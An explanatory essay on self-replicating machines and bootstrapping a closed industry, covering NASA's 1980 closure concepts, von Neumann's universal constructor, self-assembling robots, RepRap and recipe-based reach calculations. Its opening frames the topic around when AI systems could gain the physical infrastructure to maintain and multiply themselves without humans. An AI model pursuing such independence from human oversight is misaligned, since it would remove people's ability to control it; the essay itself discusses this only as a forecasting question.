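# Self-replicating machines, industrial bootstrapping and the smallest toolkit that can build everything else

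## What closure means and why the starting toolkit matters

A self-replicating machine is a machine, or a group of machines working together, that can build another of its kind from materials around it. Industrial bootstrapping is growth in which each generation of tools makes tools that the previous generation did not have. Both raise the question of which tools a builder needs at the start to make all the others. A steelworks needs motors, motors need copper wire and machine tools, and machine tools need steel. Someone who already owns all of these can keep making more of them, but it is not obvious how much more equipment someone with only a lathe and a heap of ore would need to get started. Space engineers have worked on the problem since the 1970s, because anything a factory on the Moon can make for itself does not have to be launched from Earth.

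People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence, because the abilities of AI systems are uneven. A system could know as much about metallurgy and chipmaking as any engineer and still have no furnace, chip factory or robot with good hands. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, and Lee, a technology journalist, about when to expect self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with the physical infrastructure to maintain and multiply themselves if no humans were left. Their estimates differ by decades, but they agree that it would take mines, power plants, chip factories and bodies to run them. Today people operate nearly all of that. Without their help, an AI system would have to build up from whatever equipment it could control, and whether it succeeded would depend on what that equipment was.

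### Closure

A system has closure if it can make everything it consists of and everything needed to make it. The standard definitions come from a study of lunar factories that NASA ran in the summer of 1980. In *Feasibility*, a part of the study's report, the test is whether the factory's output equals or exceeds its own components and inputs. If the factory's machines contain even one part that it cannot make, the factory lacks parts closure and cannot fully replicate itself.

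Filling one gap tends to open others. A factory that cannot make its own bearings needs a bearing machine, and must then make that machine's parts too. According to *Feasibility*, this process stops if making each kind of part requires, on average, less than one new kind. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each requires half a new kind on average. The first round adds 500 kinds, the next 250, then 125, and the total levels off at 2,000. If the average is more than one, the list grows forever and no finite factory is closed.

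We can reasonably expect the list of required machines to end. The engineers von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, whose argument the NASA report repeats, pointed out that all existing machines contain a finite number of parts, many of them common types of shafts, motors and wiring. One machine can make many kinds of part, so there are fewer manufacturing operations than parts, and fewer machines still. This shows that some finite set of machines can make every machine, but not how much space that set would take up.

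Finding such a set in practice is slow. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a long survey of the field, compare it to writing a sentence that correctly states how many of each letter it contains. Correcting one count changes the letters in the sentence, which makes other counts wrong. The NASA team's similarly repetitive procedure was to add machines until no gaps remained, then go through the design again to remove unnecessary ones.

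Besides parts, a factory has to provide its own materials, power and control. Matter closure is the ability to process all the materials the system needs, from mining to final assembly. Energy closure is the ability to supply all the power it needs, in the right form. A growing system must therefore make power equipment; in one of the NASA designs, each lunar factory makes the solar cells that its copies will run on. Information closure is the ability to control every operation without outside help. A lunar factory that operators on Earth control by radio lacks information closure, even if it doubles its machinery every year.

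Freitas and Merkle consider full information closure proven, citing the many computer viruses and artificial-life programs that copy themselves without supervision. This is good proof for software, but it carries over poorly to factories. A virus controls the copying of a file on computers that people build and power, whereas a factory's control system has to cope with cracked castings and ore of the wrong grade.

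*Feasibility* distinguishes three degrees of strictness for each kind of closure: qualitative (the system can make every part), quantitative (it can make enough of them) and throughput (it can make them fast enough). Suppose a factory contains 10,000 ball bearings of a single type and one machine that makes them. It has qualitative closure for bearings because it can make the only type it uses. But if the ore within range holds enough chromium for only 8,000 bearings, the factory lacks quantitative closure and cannot finish a copy of itself.

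Now suppose richer ore turns up, but the bearing machine makes only 1,500 bearings a year. If a bearing lasts five years, the factory uses up 2,000 a year just by running. It falls 500 short in the first year, and machines begin to stand idle. It may settle at about 7,500 bearings in use, but if one of the idle machines is the only one of its kind, the factory can no longer make everything, even in principle. A second bearing machine would solve the problem, but it would add a new set of parts to check for closure.

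### Seed, reach and vitamin parts

Closure describes a complete system. The seed is the tools, materials and knowledge present before the system starts to grow. It includes knowledge because a lathe is useless to a builder who cannot run it. The seed's reach is everything it can eventually make, directly or through tools it makes first. A small workshop may be far from closure and still have a closed industry within its reach, if it can make the tools that make the missing tools.

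A related property is capability closure. A starting set of tools and skills has this property when it can produce every physical capability in some target set, such as everything that goes into making computer chips, and can also replace itself. It must be able to replace itself because tools wear out. A starting set that built its first chip factory but wore out its only lathe and couldn't make another would have reached the target without being able to sustain it.

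Vitamin parts are parts that a nearly closed system cannot make and must import. The name refers to vitamin C, which humans have to eat and most other vertebrates make. Typical vitamin parts, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, are light and hard to manufacture. *Feasibility* cites space manufacturing studies that found 90 to 96% closure attainable, with the rest coming from Earth, though the plants in those studies made other goods and did not copy themselves. These percentages can mislead, because a factory that makes 96% of its own mass but imports its control chips still depends completely on whoever sends them.

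### Copying, growing, surviving and climbing

Discussions of self-replicating machines often conflate four abilities: self-copying, growing as a factory of specialised machines, surviving without outside help, and progressing from simple tools to advanced ones. A system can have one and lack another.

Copying can be almost trivial if the surroundings provide enough. Friedman (1996), in *The Space Studies Institute View on Self-Replication*, observed that it is fairly easy for a machine to assemble itself from complex units off a warehouse shelf, but enormously harder to do so from raw minerals. Tihamer Toth-Fejel, writing in the same newsletter, gave an extreme example of the easy case. In a row of identical robots, only the first is running. It switches on the second, which switches on the third, and so "turned-on robots" multiply. Freitas and Merkle quote a more realistic example from Eric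 Drexler, a theorist of molecular manufacturing. A blacksmith can use a set of tools to make a duplicate set, but the tools are nowhere near closure because the blacksmith supplies the skill and muscle.

A factory can grow without containing any machine that copies itself. John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded the theory of self-reproducing machines, remarked that one can divide a self-reproducing system into necessary parts that are not themselves self-reproducing. Freitas and Merkle recount that the NASA team took two designs from this. In unit replication, modeled on an organism, a single independent unit builds a complete copy of itself, and the copy can do the same. In unit growth, modeled on a factory, a population of specialized machines collectively makes more of every machine in it. For example, neither a furnace nor a lathe can copy itself, but together with enough other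 machines they can make more of both.

Friedman thought much of the literature had picked the wrong model by assuming one very complicated machine where an engineer would sensibly use many cooperating ones. The two approaches may differ little. *Feasibility* reports that the two NASA designs grew more alike as the work went on, since both needed materials processing, fabrication and assembly, and the growing factory could also build a separate copy of its seed.

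Toth-Fejel noted that animals reproduce but depend on the rest of the ecosystem to survive, whereas plants and many bacteria need only simple chemicals and energy. A machine could also survive without copying itself. *Feasibility* lists repair separately from replication and growth, as work that leaves the number, mass and complexity of machines unchanged. A station that replaced each part as it failed could survive indefinitely without multiplying. It would still have to be able to make every part, since all of them eventually fail, but it would not need the extra output required to build a second station.

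Climbing is the ability that matters most for the size of a seed, and it does not require copying. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) describes a lunar industry that begins with crude equipment and improves it with each generation. Such an industry might never be a self-replicator, even after it reaches full closure, because each generation could go on making something better than itself. *Artificial life* (2021) calls a machine that can only copy itself a "standard-replicator", and one that also produces other goods a "maker-replicator". Ralph Merkle considered standard-replicators of little value, since the point of copying is to make other things cheaply. A seed that climbs can start without the ability to copy itself, provided that it becomes able to replace its tools before they wear out.

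### Closed does not mean isolated

The word "closure" can be mistaken for thermodynamic isolation. An isolated system exchanges neither matter nor energy with its surroundings. It cannot go on building ordered machinery out of rock, because it has no fresh source of usable energy and nowhere to dump its waste heat. *Feasibility* quotes Heer's objection that a truly isolated system could not replicate itself without breaking the laws of thermodynamics.

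The NASA team accepted the physical limits on closed systems but said they didn't apply to a closed factory, which takes in sunlight and ore and gives off heat and slag like any other factory. It counts as closed because these flows are local and the factory manages them itself.

Closure therefore depends on both a machine's design and its location. A factory built mostly of iron and aluminium may be closed where the ground is rich in both, but run short of material where it is not. Anthony Francis acknowledged in the same 1996 newsletter that nobody would complain if a replicator failed inside a gas giant made of pure argon.

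### The existence proof and its limits

Friedman, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, argued that we already have an existence proof of full closure in real machines. All the factories in the United States, taken together, can evidently produce more factories, "or where else did they come from?" The claim is weaker for the United States alone, since American factories buy machines and minerals abroad, but it is hard to dispute for the whole world, where human industry makes all of its own machines. This shows that matter and energy closure are possible, but not how small a closed system could be. *Feasibility* states that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy is unknown.

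The best-known attempt to put something like this on one site was Henry Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit, which the company built between 1917 and 1928. According to the Henry Ford museum's *History & Timeline*, the site had ore docks, coke ovens, steel furnaces, rolling mills, a glassworks, a tyre plant, a tool and die plant and a hundred miles of its own railway. Its power plant could have lit a city the size of Detroit. Freitas and Merkle credit the Rouge with nearly 100% closure in making and assembling car parts, and say that its rubber came straight from Ford's plantations in Brazil.

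Ford aimed for total self-sufficiency, but The Henry Ford's *Ford Rouge Factory Tour* (2025) says that he never completely achieved it and that the Rouge never had fewer than 6,000 suppliers. His attempt to grow his own rubber in Brazil also failed. The Henry Ford's *Ford Rubber Plantations in Brazil* (2025) records that workers first tapped the trees commercially in 1942, fourteen years after the first settlers arrived, and got 750 tons. That was about 2% of the 38,000 tons the company needed each year. After the war, Ford sold the plantations, which had cost $20 million, to the Brazilian government for $250,000.

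Even without outside suppliers, the Rouge would have been closed only with respect to cars. It turned ore into Model As, but to replicate itself it would also have had to turn ore into blast furnaces, glass rollers and locomotives, which would have taken much more than a tool and die plant. The Rouge is therefore only a partial case of closure, both because it relied on suppliers and because it could not make all its own equipment. It mainly shows how many outside firms even a determined and very rich manufacturer still needed.

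It also employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and this dependence on people is the main objection to the existence proof. Human industry does not produce its own workers, and it would soon halt if people stopped having children. Freitas and Merkle give two replies. First, medicine might one day abolish ageing, in which case an economy of people who never reproduced could last indefinitely. Second, they argue that an economy which produces all of its own structure is properly called self-replicating whether people or machines control it.

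The first reply depends on a medicine that does not exist, and it addresses the workers' mortality but not the economy's need for them. The second is better, but it is partly a choice about how to use a word. It also treats people only as a source of control, but people in actual factories fit parts, clear jams and repair what breaks, so without them the system loses matter closure too.

How much human involvement matters depends on what one is trying to prove. Evan Malone, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, asked whether a factory in which humans carry out an AI's commands is more or less self-replicating than one in which robots carry out commands from humans. Both systems might be closed if the people are counted as part of them, but the machines alone are not closed in either case. Friedman wrote that there is so far no existence proof for a factory that replicates without human intervention,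 except the analogy with living things.

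## The universal constructor and the machines that have copied themselves

Nobody has built a factory that replicates without people, but von Neumann showed in the late 1940s that one is logically possible. Many people had doubted this, and *Theoretical Background*, the theory review in the 1980 NASA report, lists the usual objections. One is that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, just as an assembly line makes cars but no number of cars could make an assembly line. Another is that a machine needs a description of itself to build a copy. Since the description is part of the machine, it has to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

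Von Neumann answered both objections with one design. He outlined it in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and presented it again in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. The Illinois lectures appear in von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which his colleague Arthur Burks edited and completed after his death.

### A description used twice

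The design consists of three machines and a description:

- The constructor, A, reads a description of a machine and builds that machine from parts lying around it. It can do this for every machine that the parts allow, which makes it a universal constructor.
- The copier, B, duplicates descriptions without acting on them.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on at the right moments, joins their products together and cuts them loose.
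- The description is a long chain of parts that encodes a machine, much as a punched tape would. Von Neumann wrote φ(X) for the description of a machine X.

Von Neumann thought a machine could copy an object by inspecting it directly, without a description, but that such a machine would be harder to design. The parts of a real machine connect in every direction, so an inspecting machine would have trouble keeping track of which ones it had already recorded. A description in the form of a chain is easy to copy because it runs in a single line.

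Reproduction begins with the machine A + B + C and, attached to it, φ(A + B + C).

1. C switches on B, which turns the single description into three.
2. C switches on A, which follows one of the three to build a new A + B + C, using up that description as it goes.
3. C ties one of the two remaining descriptions to the new machine, cuts the new machine loose, and keeps the other description.

In the lecture, B made only two copies of the description, so the parent gave its last one to its offspring and could not reproduce again. Burks added in a note that a third copy leaves both machines complete.

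The description φ(A + B + C) covers machines A, B and C but not itself, which avoids an endless series of descriptions. Suppose the three machines contain 1,000 parts and each part takes five links of chain to describe. The description is then 5,000 links long. If it also had to describe its own links, it would need another 25,000, then 125,000 to describe those, and so on without end. In von Neumann's scheme, A follows the chain to build the 1,000 parts, and B copies the 5,000 links without interpreting them. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways.

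The reasoning may still seem circular, since C is part of the machine whose construction it controls. Von Neumann replied that he had defined A, B and C for any machine X before he substituted A + B + C for X. In the 1948 lecture he made the same point in terms of time, saying that the three machines exist before anyone writes their description and that attaching the description does not change them.

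The scheme also covers machines that do something besides reproduce. If the description is φ(A + B + C + D), where D is any other machine, each generation makes a D along with its copy of the rest. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the early work on self-reproducing machines, a large part of von Neumann's aim was to have machines that could perform arbitrary tasks as well as copy themselves, and Turing's universal computer gave him the idea of a universal constructor.

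The constructor is "universal" only in the sense that it can build every machine that its given kinds of part allow. If the parts are girders and switches, it can build every possible arrangement of them, but it can't make a ball bearing. This limit matters for the question of starting toolkits.

### The threshold of complexity

Von Neumann thought there was some truth in the belief that machines make only simpler machines. In the Illinois lectures he said this seems obvious from machine tools, since a maker has to contain a full description of its product as well as the means of building it. The opposite seemed just as obvious to him from living things, which produce their equals and, over many generations, have produced far more elaborate descendants. By "complication" he meant the ability to do difficult things, rather than intricacy of structure.

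Von Neumann concluded that both claims are true, but on different sides of a threshold. Below some minimum number of parts, a machine can only make machines simpler than itself, so the line soon ends. For example, a machine might make presses that can only make spoons, which can't make anything. Above the minimum, a machine can make its equal or something better, and the process can become explosive. He guessed that a machine built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part would need millions of parts to reach the minimum, though he said he had no good estimate.

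A constructor above the threshold can make something more complicated than itself because the extra complication is in the description. As von Neumann explained in 1948, a larger product needs longer instructions but no change to the constructor. He noted that random changes to the description could, in principle, produce these longer instructions. A change to the part that covers A, B or C will usually leave the offspring sterile. A change to the part that covers D gives offspring that still reproduce, but they make a slightly different D and pass the difference on. He used this inheritance to distinguish his machines from growing crystals, which multiply but don't pass on such changes.

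Later work formalized the threshold. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* assigns each machine a "generation rank" and proves that in most cases the rank falls irreversibly from parent to offspring. It also proves that a threshold of rank exists, which quantifies what a machine needs for its offspring to keep its ability to reproduce.

The figure of millions means little by itself, because it depends on what counts as a part. Von Neumann made this point, and added that a designer could reduce the list to a single kind of part by giving that part every function. If the parts are like Toth-Fejel's robots, which only need switching on, copying takes almost no complexity.

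*Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes, describes the threshold as the point beyond which machines reproduce with no outside control and may grow more complex. The condition about outside control matters when applying the idea to a workshop. Drexler's blacksmith has only simple tools, yet smithies eventually led to steelworks because people supplied the descriptions and the control. The threshold therefore applies to a set of tools together with whatever runs them, and it sets no minimum size for the tools alone.

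### A lake of parts and a grid of cells

Von Neumann first pictured his machine as a physical object among floating spare parts, an idea Burks called the kinematic model. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) compares the setting to an endless lake with parts of every kind drifting at random on its surface. In lectures to friends in June 1948, von Neumann described eight kinds of part. Four handle signals: one passes on a signal if either of two inputs is on, another does so only if both are on, a third lets one input block another, and the fourth produces signals. The other four are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts to zero length when it receives a signal, a part that welds and a part that cuts.

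These are enough for construction work. To join two girders, the machine places one muscle between them and another between a girder and the welder. When both muscles contract, the girder ends and the welder meet at one point, and a signal to the welder fixes the joint. To find the parts it needs, the machine tests whatever drifts against it. A signal part passes on a pulse, a muscle shortens, and a girder does neither.

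The picture is easy to follow but hard to make exact. Burks explained that a full set of rules for how the parts move, touch and grip would be complicated and teach little. The motions are too far from real mechanics to interest an engineer and have too little to do with organization and control to help a logician. Von Neumann replaced the lake with an endless grid of square cells at the suggestion of another mathematician, Stanislaw Ulam.

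Each cell is in one of 29 states. At every clock tick it takes a new state that depends on its own state and those of its four neighbours. One state is blank. Sixteen carry signals, and each of these is one of two types, points in one of four directions, and is either on or off. Four more join and branch the signals, and the remaining eight occur only briefly, while a blank cell is changing to another state. A machine in this world is a pattern of cells. It builds by growing an arm of signal cells into blank territory and sending pulses down it that convert the cells at the tip, one at a time, into the states the description specifies. When the new pattern is complete, the parent copies the description into it, sends a pulse to start it, and withdraws the arm.

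Von Neumann died before finishing the design. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first fully working version in 1995, using a slightly enlarged system with 32 states. The body of their machine occupies 6,329 cells and its description occupies 145,315, about 23 times as many. Making one copy takes 63 billion ticks. In 1995 the designers had not seen the machine finish, but a desktop computer can now run the whole process in minutes.

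In 1968 the British computer scientist Edgar Codd showed that a universal constructor is possible in a grid with only eight states per cell. He never laid out a complete self-copying machine. Tim Hutton did so in 2009, after correcting some small errors in Codd's design, and the machine filled 283 million cells. In 1984 Christopher Langton simplified further by giving up universality. His machine is a small loop of cells with signals running round it. At a junction, each signal is copied. One copy keeps circling, and the other travels down an arm, making it grow and turn until it closes into a second loop. The loop still uses its description both as instructions and as data to copy, but it can build only another loop.

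| Grid | States per cell | Universal constructor | Cells in a self-copying machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | 29 | yes | 130,622 |
| Codd | 8 | yes | 283,126,588 |
| Devore's variant of Codd's | 8 | yes | 94,794 |
| Langton's loops | 8 | no | 86 |

These sizes depend on the design, and a better design might be smaller. John Devore's variant of Codd's rules has the same number of states as the original but needs about 3,000 times fewer cells. Even so, the gap between 86 cells and about 95,000 is a fair indication that copying alone takes few cells and that most of the larger machine is needed for building other things.

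### What the models take for granted

Von Neumann acknowledged that assuming a list of elementary parts throws "half of the problem out the window", and possibly the more important half. He meant how the parts come to exist, since his constructor does no mining, smelting or machining. The NASA team made the same complaint about the kinematic model, whose parts are freely available and already quite advanced.

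A self-replicating machine can fairly be given some starting material, since even a closed factory takes in ore. The difficulty is deciding how close to raw matter its parts should be. Von Neumann warned that parts that are too large already contain the ability to be explained, while with parts as small as atoms the designer gets caught up in physics problems. He thought only common sense could settle on a size in between. An engineer starting from a quarry doesn't have this choice and has to begin with rock.

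Von Neumann also put off the problem of energy, and thought he might later add a battery to the list of parts. The lake also obscures how long it takes to collect the parts. If there are twelve equally common kinds, the machine will pick up about twelve parts for every one it can use, so a machine of a million parts takes some 12 million tries. If one essential kind is a thousand times scarcer than the others, the wait for it may determine how long the whole process takes. This does not affect von Neumann's proof, which gives the machine unlimited time, but in a real factory it would be a failure of throughput closure. Von Neumann studied how industries keep one another supplied in a separate model of economic growth.

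A cell in the grid is in one state or another and cannot be a tenth of a millimetre too wide, so the problem of precision does not arise. Real shafts and bearings vary, and if a machine cuts parts slightly worse than its own, its copies will cut worse parts still. The machinery can become less accurate with each generation even while its digital description stays perfect.

Neither model includes wear, and the cellular machine is poorly equipped to cope with damage. The NASA team noted that it is very sensitive to stray signals and cannot determine the state of an unknown cell, which severely limits repair. Its arm operates as if the cells ahead were blank. When someone asked von Neumann in 1948 about machines that service themselves, he saw no obstacle in principle but conceded that injured tissue tends to heal, while industrial materials mostly do not.

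He did have a method for errors in computation. A computer that makes one mistake in 10 billion operations will make about 100 in a problem that needs a trillion, so its answer will be useless. His method runs three such computers side by side, compares their results after every operation and accepts the majority. The group goes wrong only if two computers err on the same operation, and the chance of that happening anywhere in the problem is about one in 33 million. Voting works here because correct answers are identical. It cannot restore the accuracy of three worn lathes, and even where it does work, it triples the equipment that the system must be able to replace.

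The proof also does not show how small a self-replicating machine can be. Von Neumann wrote that he was establishing that certain machines exist, and could not show that his constructions were the best possible or that he had made the fewest possible assumptions. The universal constructor shows that a machine's need for its own description does not prevent it from copying itself, but it is not evidence that a small seed can grow into an industry.

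### Robots that assemble robots

The physical machines that have copied themselves are much like the kinematic model, in that they assembled their copies from finished parts that someone supplied.

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, built some of the simplest self-copying machines and described them in *Self-Reproducing Machines*, a 1959 article in Scientific American. He shook shaped blocks in a tray. Loose blocks slid about without joining, but if he put in two blocks already hooked together, the pair tilted its neighbours so that they hooked into further pairs of the same kind. Penrose supplied the blocks, the tray and the shaking, so only the arrangement came from the original pair. The copies could only take arrangements that he had already cut into the blocks.

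The best-known modern example came from Cornell University. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and colleagues, 2005) describes modular robots made of cubes. Each robot is a stack that reproduces by bending over, picking up another cube and setting it down to begin a second stack. According to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*, a robot four cubes high made a copy in two and a half minutes, and the unfinished copy helped in its own construction. Stopping the stack from toppling was one of the hard parts, and the team expected practical difficulties with taller robots.

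Each cube was a sophisticated product about the size of a fist. Peter Weiss reported in Science News that its two plastic halves, which swivel against each other, contained a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets, among other parts. The experimenters placed new cubes at feeding stations, and the robot drew power from plates in the table. With 40 spare cubes, it could have produced ten more robots and would then have stopped, because nothing on the table could make a cube.

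Hod Lipson, who led the work, was open about this dependence. He told The Engineer, a trade magazine, that self-replication is a continuum rather than something a system simply has or lacks. That seems right, so the useful question about any such robot is how much it relies on its surroundings to copy itself.

Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University explored this more fully than anyone else. Freitas and Merkle quote the group's definition of self-replication, "the process of assembling a functional robot from passive components", where the result is an exact copy of the assembler. The definition does not cover making the components. Freitas and Merkle recount that the earliest prototypes came from a one-semester course in the spring of 2002, in which eight groups of students designed robots to make copies of themselves. The students supplied the modules and operated the robots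 by remote control.

The group's later robots worked without a driver, and one with no memory assembled seven subsystems into a copy of itself. A robot without memory cannot store a plan, so the order of the work has to come from somewhere else, such as the layout of the workspace. The experimenters therefore supplied part of the information by arranging the floor, whereas in von Neumann's scheme the parts drift at random and the machine carries all the instructions. A team at MIT came closer to that scheme in 2005 with electronic tiles that copied a short string of tiles from randomly scattered pieces, using control logic built into each tile.

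Chirikjian's group also proposed a way to measure the difference. They counted the active elements inside each subsystem and the connections between subsystems, and compared the complexity of the whole robot with that of its individual parts. A robot with 60 active elements may need to make only two connections if it copies itself from three 20-element modules, because the other connections are already made inside the modules. It would have to make at least 59 if it started from single elements. The measure also accounts for how evenly the complexity is spread, since otherwise a robot could score well by fitting 59 screws to an already finished robot.

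By this standard, recent machines that build or absorb other machines have advanced assembly more than they have reduced what people must supply. Bray and Groß (2023), in *Recent Developments in Self-Assembling Multi-Robot Systems*, found a wide range of new designs. In 2022 an MIT group described robots made of the same lattice blocks as the structures they build. These robots can add blocks to a wall or to another robot, and can help assemble a larger robot for larger jobs. The blocks come ready-made and can carry power and data. In 2025 Lipson, by then at Columbia University, and his colleagues presented what they called robot metabolism. Their units are bars that lengthen and shorten and have magnetic ends. The bars crawl together into triangles and pyramids, and can take in loose bars or bars from other robots. One pyramid picked up a spare bar, used it as a walking stick, and went downhill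 about two-thirds faster. Each bar came with its own motors, battery and electronics.

A robot that can take these bars from a broken neighbour needs fewer new ones. But reuse does not increase the number of bars, so a population that relied only on reuse would shrink as the bars wore out, however good the robots became at rearranging them.

In all of these machines, simpler parts require a more complex assembler. An assembler can be very simple if its parts are complex enough to align themselves, lock together and start working when joined. Penrose's pair of blocks is the extreme case. If the parts are simple, the machine has to position, fasten, wire and test them, which makes it more complex and gives it more parts to copy. The cube robots needed only four parts, but each contained a microprocessor, and making microprocessors is far harder than stacking cubes.

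Some researchers have started by making parts instead of assembling bought ones. Moses, Yamaguchi and Chirikjian (2009) proposed a "cyclic fabrication system", a network of materials, tools and processes that can produce all or most of its own components. They reported some first steps: a manipulator that can handle modules of the kind it consists of, an electric motor made largely from raw materials, and some basic tools. They had not completed such a system, but making a motor this way does more towards closure than assembling bought motors faster.

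### RepRap and the percentage problem

RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, is probably the most successful attempt to make a machine that produces its own parts. Its name is short for "replicating rapid prototyper". It melts plastic and lays it down in thin layers, and it can print the plastic parts of another RepRap. A person buys the remaining parts and assembles the printer. In von Neumann's terms, RepRap is a constructor for a single material, with a human as controller and assembler.

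Ellery (2016), in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, listed the parts a RepRap cannot print: the threaded metal rods that stiffen its frame, fastenings, electric motors, electronics and sensors. To work alone, it would also need a way to assemble its parts, a way to move around and dig up raw materials, and a source of power. Its plastic comes from a chemical industry that the printer does not reproduce.

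The percentage of itself that a RepRap can make depends on what one counts. The table below describes an imaginary printer of this type, with round numbers to make the arithmetic easy.

| Group of parts | Pieces | Mass (kg) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed plastic parts | 50 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Rods and frame | 20 | 3.0 | 40 |
| Nuts, bolts and washers | 250 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Bearings and belts | 20 | 0.5 | 30 |
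| Motors | 5 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Electronics, sensors, heater and power supply | 15 | 1.5 | 130 |
| Total | 360 | 8.0 | 300 |

The printer makes 50 of its 360 pieces, or 14%. The share rises to 45% if we leave out nuts, bolts and washers as trivial. The printer makes 12.5% of itself by mass and about 7% by cost.

Each of these figures can improve without the printer becoming any more independent. If every plastic part is made twice as heavy, the share by mass rises from 12.5% to 22%. If the plastic parts snap together, as they largely do in a RepRap variant called Snappy, most of the bolts disappear and the share by number rises towards 45%. This helps someone short of bolts, but the motors and chips still come from outside.

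Cost is a somewhat better guide to difficulty, since hard things tend to be expensive. But it measures what a part costs when the factories already exist. A control chip may sell for a few dollars because its maker spreads the cost of a foundry over millions of chips. Ellery estimated that a modern foundry costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 different physical and chemical processes. A printer with nobody to buy from would need the whole foundry to make its first chip. If we measure difficulty by the price of the equipment each part requires, the $300 printer that makes the plastic parts accounts for only three millionths of one percent of the total, because the chips alone require a $10 billion plant.

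That last figure is too harsh for the RepRap, which was meant for people who have shops. For a seed that must survive without shops, it is closer to the truth than 45% because it shows where the remaining work lies. Redesigning the machine also changes the figure, and Ellery took this approach. He ruled out the chip foundry and considered computing with relays or vacuum tubes, which are bulkier and slower but much easier to make.

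Ellery regarded the electric motor as the key part. He argued that lathes, mills, drills and pumps are all arrangements of motors, so a system that could print a complete motor could print almost any machine. His own prototypes suggest that this is too hopeful. One motor with printed plastic parts had too much friction because the printed layers were too coarse. A second version, in aluminium and steel, turned well but managed only about one revolution per second, because the wires that drove it had to heat and cool on every turn. He then printed the steel core layers of a conventional motor as a single piece, joined by small struts that he expected to let stray electric currents through. He saw no fundamental obstacle in these problems but expected a long process. Even with a printed motor, a lathe would still need a straight bed and a cutting tool harder than the metal it cuts.

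## How a toolkit's reach can be calculated

Whether a printed motor can lead to a lathe, and the lathe to other machines, depends on what each machine takes to make. We can write these needs as recipes and calculate a seed's reach by tracking what it can make. Each recipe lists the inputs it uses up, the tools it needs but leaves intact, and its output. *The expected number of viable autocatalytic sets in chemical reaction systems* (2020) gives the example of making a wooden table, which uses up wood and nails but leaves the hammer free for the next job.

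The calculation starts with a pile containing the seed and the free raw materials. It runs every recipe whose inputs and tools are all in the pile, then adds the outputs. The new items may make other recipes feasible, so it goes through the list again until a whole pass adds nothing. The final pile is the seed's reach. The order of the recipes doesn't affect the result because nothing ever leaves the pile.

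Capability closure requires self-maintenance as well as reach. Because tools wear out, the system must be able to remake every tool it continues to use.

### A nine-recipe industry

Suppose ore and sand are freely available and the recipes below are the only ones. A mill cuts metal with a rotating tool, a winder makes motor coils, and "chip line" stands for a whole chip factory.

| Product | Inputs | Tools |
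|---|---|---|
| Furnace | sand | arm |
| Casting | ore | furnace |
| Lathe | castings | arm, lathe |
| Mill | castings | arm, lathe |
| Winder | castings | arm, lathe |
| Motor | castings | mill, winder |
| Chip | sand | chip line |
| Arm | motors, chips | mill |
| Chip line | castings, chips | mill, arm |

A robot arm and a furnace can make castings and more furnaces, but nothing else. Cutting parts from a casting requires a lathe, and the only recipe for making a lathe also requires one.

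With one lathe added to the seed, the workshop can make more lathes, then mills and winders, then motors. It can now make most of the things in the table, but it has no chips, so it cannot make an arm. When its only arm wears out, it can make no more furnaces, lathes, mills or winders, and the rest of the equipment eventually wears out too.

A seed of an arm, a lathe and a chip line closes, meaning that the system can eventually remake every tool in the table. The first pass produces furnaces and chips, the second castings, the third mills and winders, the fourth motors and new chip lines, and the fifth new arms. All three starting tools are necessary, because the system needs the arm to make a furnace, the lathe to cut anything, and the chip line to make chips.

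The chip line is by far the worst item to have to start with, but the table shows that building one requires chips, not an existing chip line. The toolkit can therefore include a box of chips instead, as long as it holds enough to build the first chip line.

With a tenth recipe added, the arm can file and scrape castings into a lathe without any other machine. This method is slow, but it only has to work once. The arm makes a furnace, the furnace makes castings, and the arm makes a lathe from them. Mills and winders follow, then motors and a chip line built with chips from the stock. An arm and a finite stock of chips are therefore enough to reach the whole industry and maintain it.

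### Running out of chips and running out of time

The pile method ignores quantities, which can determine whether a seed succeeds. Suppose a chip line takes 100 chips to build and an arm takes 20. A seed with exactly 100 chips succeeds only if it uses them all on the chip line. If it builds a spare arm first, only 80 chips are left, so it can never build the chip line, and the workshop fails after making at most four more arms.

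*Computing minimal nutrient sets from metabolic networks via linear constraint solving* criticises an earlier method for a similar mistake. Suppose two units of A make one of B, and one of B makes one of A. Each trip round this loop loses half the material, but a method that ignores quantities can count B as available from nothing, because A comes from B and B comes from A.

A seed can also fail because a machine wears out too soon. Suppose the arm lasts 5,000 working hours and needs 500 for the furnace, 3,000 for the hand-made lathe, 200 each for the mill and winder, and 1,000 for the chip line. It finishes after 4,900 hours, with 100 to spare. If the lathe takes 10% longer, the arm fails 200 hours before the chip line is complete. Twenty extra chips would prevent this, because the builder could make a second arm as soon as the mill and winder were running. A small addition to the starting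 stock can therefore make up for a slow recipe, but only if the builder knows in advance that the recipe is slow.

### The same calculation in chemistry

Biochemists use the pile method and call it network expansion. In *Biosynthetic Potentials of Metabolites and Their Hierarchical Organization*, the pile starts with one compound plus water and oxygen. The procedure adds the products of every reaction whose starting materials are in the pile, and repeats until nothing new appears. The final pile is the compound's "scope", or reach.

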